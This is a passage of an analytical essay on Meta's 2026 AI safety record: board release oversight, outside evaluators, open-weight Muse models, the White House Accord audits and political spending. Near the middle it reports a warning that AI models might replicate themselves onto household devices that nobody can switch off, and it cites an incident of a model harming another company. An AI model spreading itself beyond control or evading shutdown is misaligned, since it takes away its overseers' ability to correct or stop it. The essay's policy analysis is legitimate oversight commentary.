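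Meta announced no change in its position after Wang's essay. The essay describes a danger that no company could remove alone, and it seems to support coordination, because it says a good outcome probably depends on "the whole industry" leaving the default path. But when critics pressed him, Wang defended Meta by listing what it had done alone, and he repeated two of the arguments Zuckerberg had used in September to explain why a coordinated slowdown was unnecessary.

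Two weeks before the essay appeared, Yank-Jacobs remarked that Zuckerberg had not joined the calls for pacing. Wang could have changed that with one sentence supporting a joint slowdown. He may have thought that was up to Zuckerberg, since Zuckerberg is his chief executive and controls the company.

### Who can stop a release

Meta has set up one check on its own releases. In August Zuckerberg said that a new, independent committee of Meta's board would approve the company's safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. The committee is a stronger check than a statement of values, because directors would find it awkward to ignore a clear violation of written criteria they had approved.

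Heath points out that Zuckerberg's special shares weaken this check by letting him effectively decide who sits on the board, so the test will be whether the committee can stop a release "when commercial pressure is at its highest".

The creation of the nonvoting shares in October shows how much power Zuckerberg has. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) records that a special committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan, which Zuckerberg's holding companies then approved on their own. The special committee may have judged the plan entirely on its merits. But a safety committee would matter most when it disagreed with Zuckerberg, and its members would know that he could replace them.

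The other weakness is that the committee has power only over releases, not over self-improvement inside the laboratory. Meta could make its rule match the warning by extending the committee's authority to internal use.

The August hack shows that release criteria alone are not enough, because a model can harm another company while its developers are still working on it. Meta was not unusual, since OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledged security lapses in 2026. But the incident casts some doubt on Zuckerberg's view that companies' incentives will keep their models safe, because those incentives already existed when it happened.

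Outside evaluators could monitor what the board does not. In his September post, Zuckerberg called independent evaluation "industry best practice" and wanted more evaluators to exist. He wrote that Meta Superintelligence Labs already used them "in several areas", which he did not name. His rivals promised closer scrutiny, with Amodei committing Anthropic to independent evaluators with access like that of employees and Altman replying that OpenAI would "do the same". Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI later announced at least some form of embedded evaluators. Unlike someone testing a finished product, an evaluator working inside a laboratory can see systems that the company has no plans to release.

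| Conduct in 2026 | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Held back the Muse assistant for several months | Delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks | Limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| Coordinated pacing | Rejected it | Proposed it | Supported it |
| Outside evaluators | Used them "in several areas" | Promised them access like employees' | Promised the same and announced a partial version |

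The first row lists different kinds of delay. OpenAI delayed because officials asked it to. Anthropic's delay comes before a model is built, so it can slow the growth of the company's abilities, whereas Meta's affected only when customers got a product. On the evidence in the table, Anthropic's conduct fits Wang's warning better than Meta's does, though all three companies were still trying to build more capable models.

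### Models that Meta cannot take back

In August, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a single consumer graphics chip, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios described the two as the largest American open-source models. The Muse Spark version, called Muse Spark Open, was available two weeks before Wang's essay.

The contrast with the Muse assistant is hard to explain if the aim is caution. Meta runs the assistant on its own computers, so if someone finds a dangerous flaw, it can correct the model that evening or switch it off. Meta still thought the assistant needed several more months of safety work. It cannot correct or switch off the copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded, and a release that cannot be undone should have to meet a stricter standard.

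Meta can reasonably argue that its open weights add little danger. Muse Spark 1.2 was well behind the leaders by November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download, was better than even the later Muse Spark 1.3. A criminal with a choice of free models would have little reason to prefer Meta's. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model without the company's permission, and they keep power from concentrating in a few laboratories, the danger Zuckerberg fears most.

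This defense works for Muse Spark Open, but it becomes weaker each time Meta uses it. If every company publishes whatever is slightly worse than the best free model, the best free model keeps improving and nobody takes responsibility for a dangerous step. The defense also depends on the leaders' models being safe enough to copy a few months later. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned on 12 October that AI models might be able to replicate themselves "within months", most likely on household devices such as smart ovens and televisions, where nobody can turn them off centrally. If a model with that ability were open, people who wanted it to spread would not have to steal it.

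Wang does not mention open weights in his essay. If he believes that people may be unable to control systems much more capable than themselves, Meta should be able to name an ability that would make it stop publishing weights. Zuckerberg instead plans to adjust once harmful examples emerge, but by then the weights would already be on other people's computers.

### The White House Accord and Meta's politics

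Meta made its most specific promises about oversight to the government. On 29 September 2026, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only AI that surpasses people. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

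Meta had approved of auditing in general terms, and now it has a deadline. In September Zuckerberg wrote of independent evaluation that "other labs can just do this too", and six companies now share that deadline. But the commitments are voluntary, so Meta could miss a deadline without breaking a law. The companies must also choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so it is hard to know what the auditors will check. The value of the audits depends largely on whether auditors can inspect unreleased systems and how computing power is divided, or can only read each company's own policies.

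The Accord does not show that Meta responded to Wang's warning, because Meta signed it eight weeks before the essay appeared, and the December deadlines apply equally to companies whose executives wrote no such essay. As Reuters describes them, the deadlines concern oversight, not the pace of development, so Zuckerberg could accept them without changing his mind about pacing.

Meta has also spent money to influence how the public and politicians treat AI. On the day of the August essay, it announced a $1 billion fund for communities near its American data centers and a workforce academy with free training and guaranteed jobs. Heath saw the essay and the recent advertising campaign as a response to growing public hostility to AI, including the backlash against data centers. The essay ends with four policy commitments, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions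 advertising once*. Helping towns that host data centers is good and addresses complaints about electricity and jobs, but it does nothing about the loss of control.

Meta's election spending is harder to reconcile with the warning. In September 2025 Axios reported that Meta was putting tens of millions of dollars into a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to fight state technology laws it considered too burdensome. But the report came more than a year before Wang's essay, and a company can oppose a badly written law for good reasons. Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed. It called for mandatory testing, then circulated a draft bill that critics found weak.

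Wang says the whole industry has to change course, and Zuckerberg will not agree to a joint slowdown. The most obvious way left to get what Wang asks for is a law that applies to every laboratory, since a law, unlike a voluntary commitment, can bind a company that would rather not slow down. Meta could support such a law without first pausing any of its own work. Zuckerberg already wants all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to people, and he could ask Congress to set a specific percentage.
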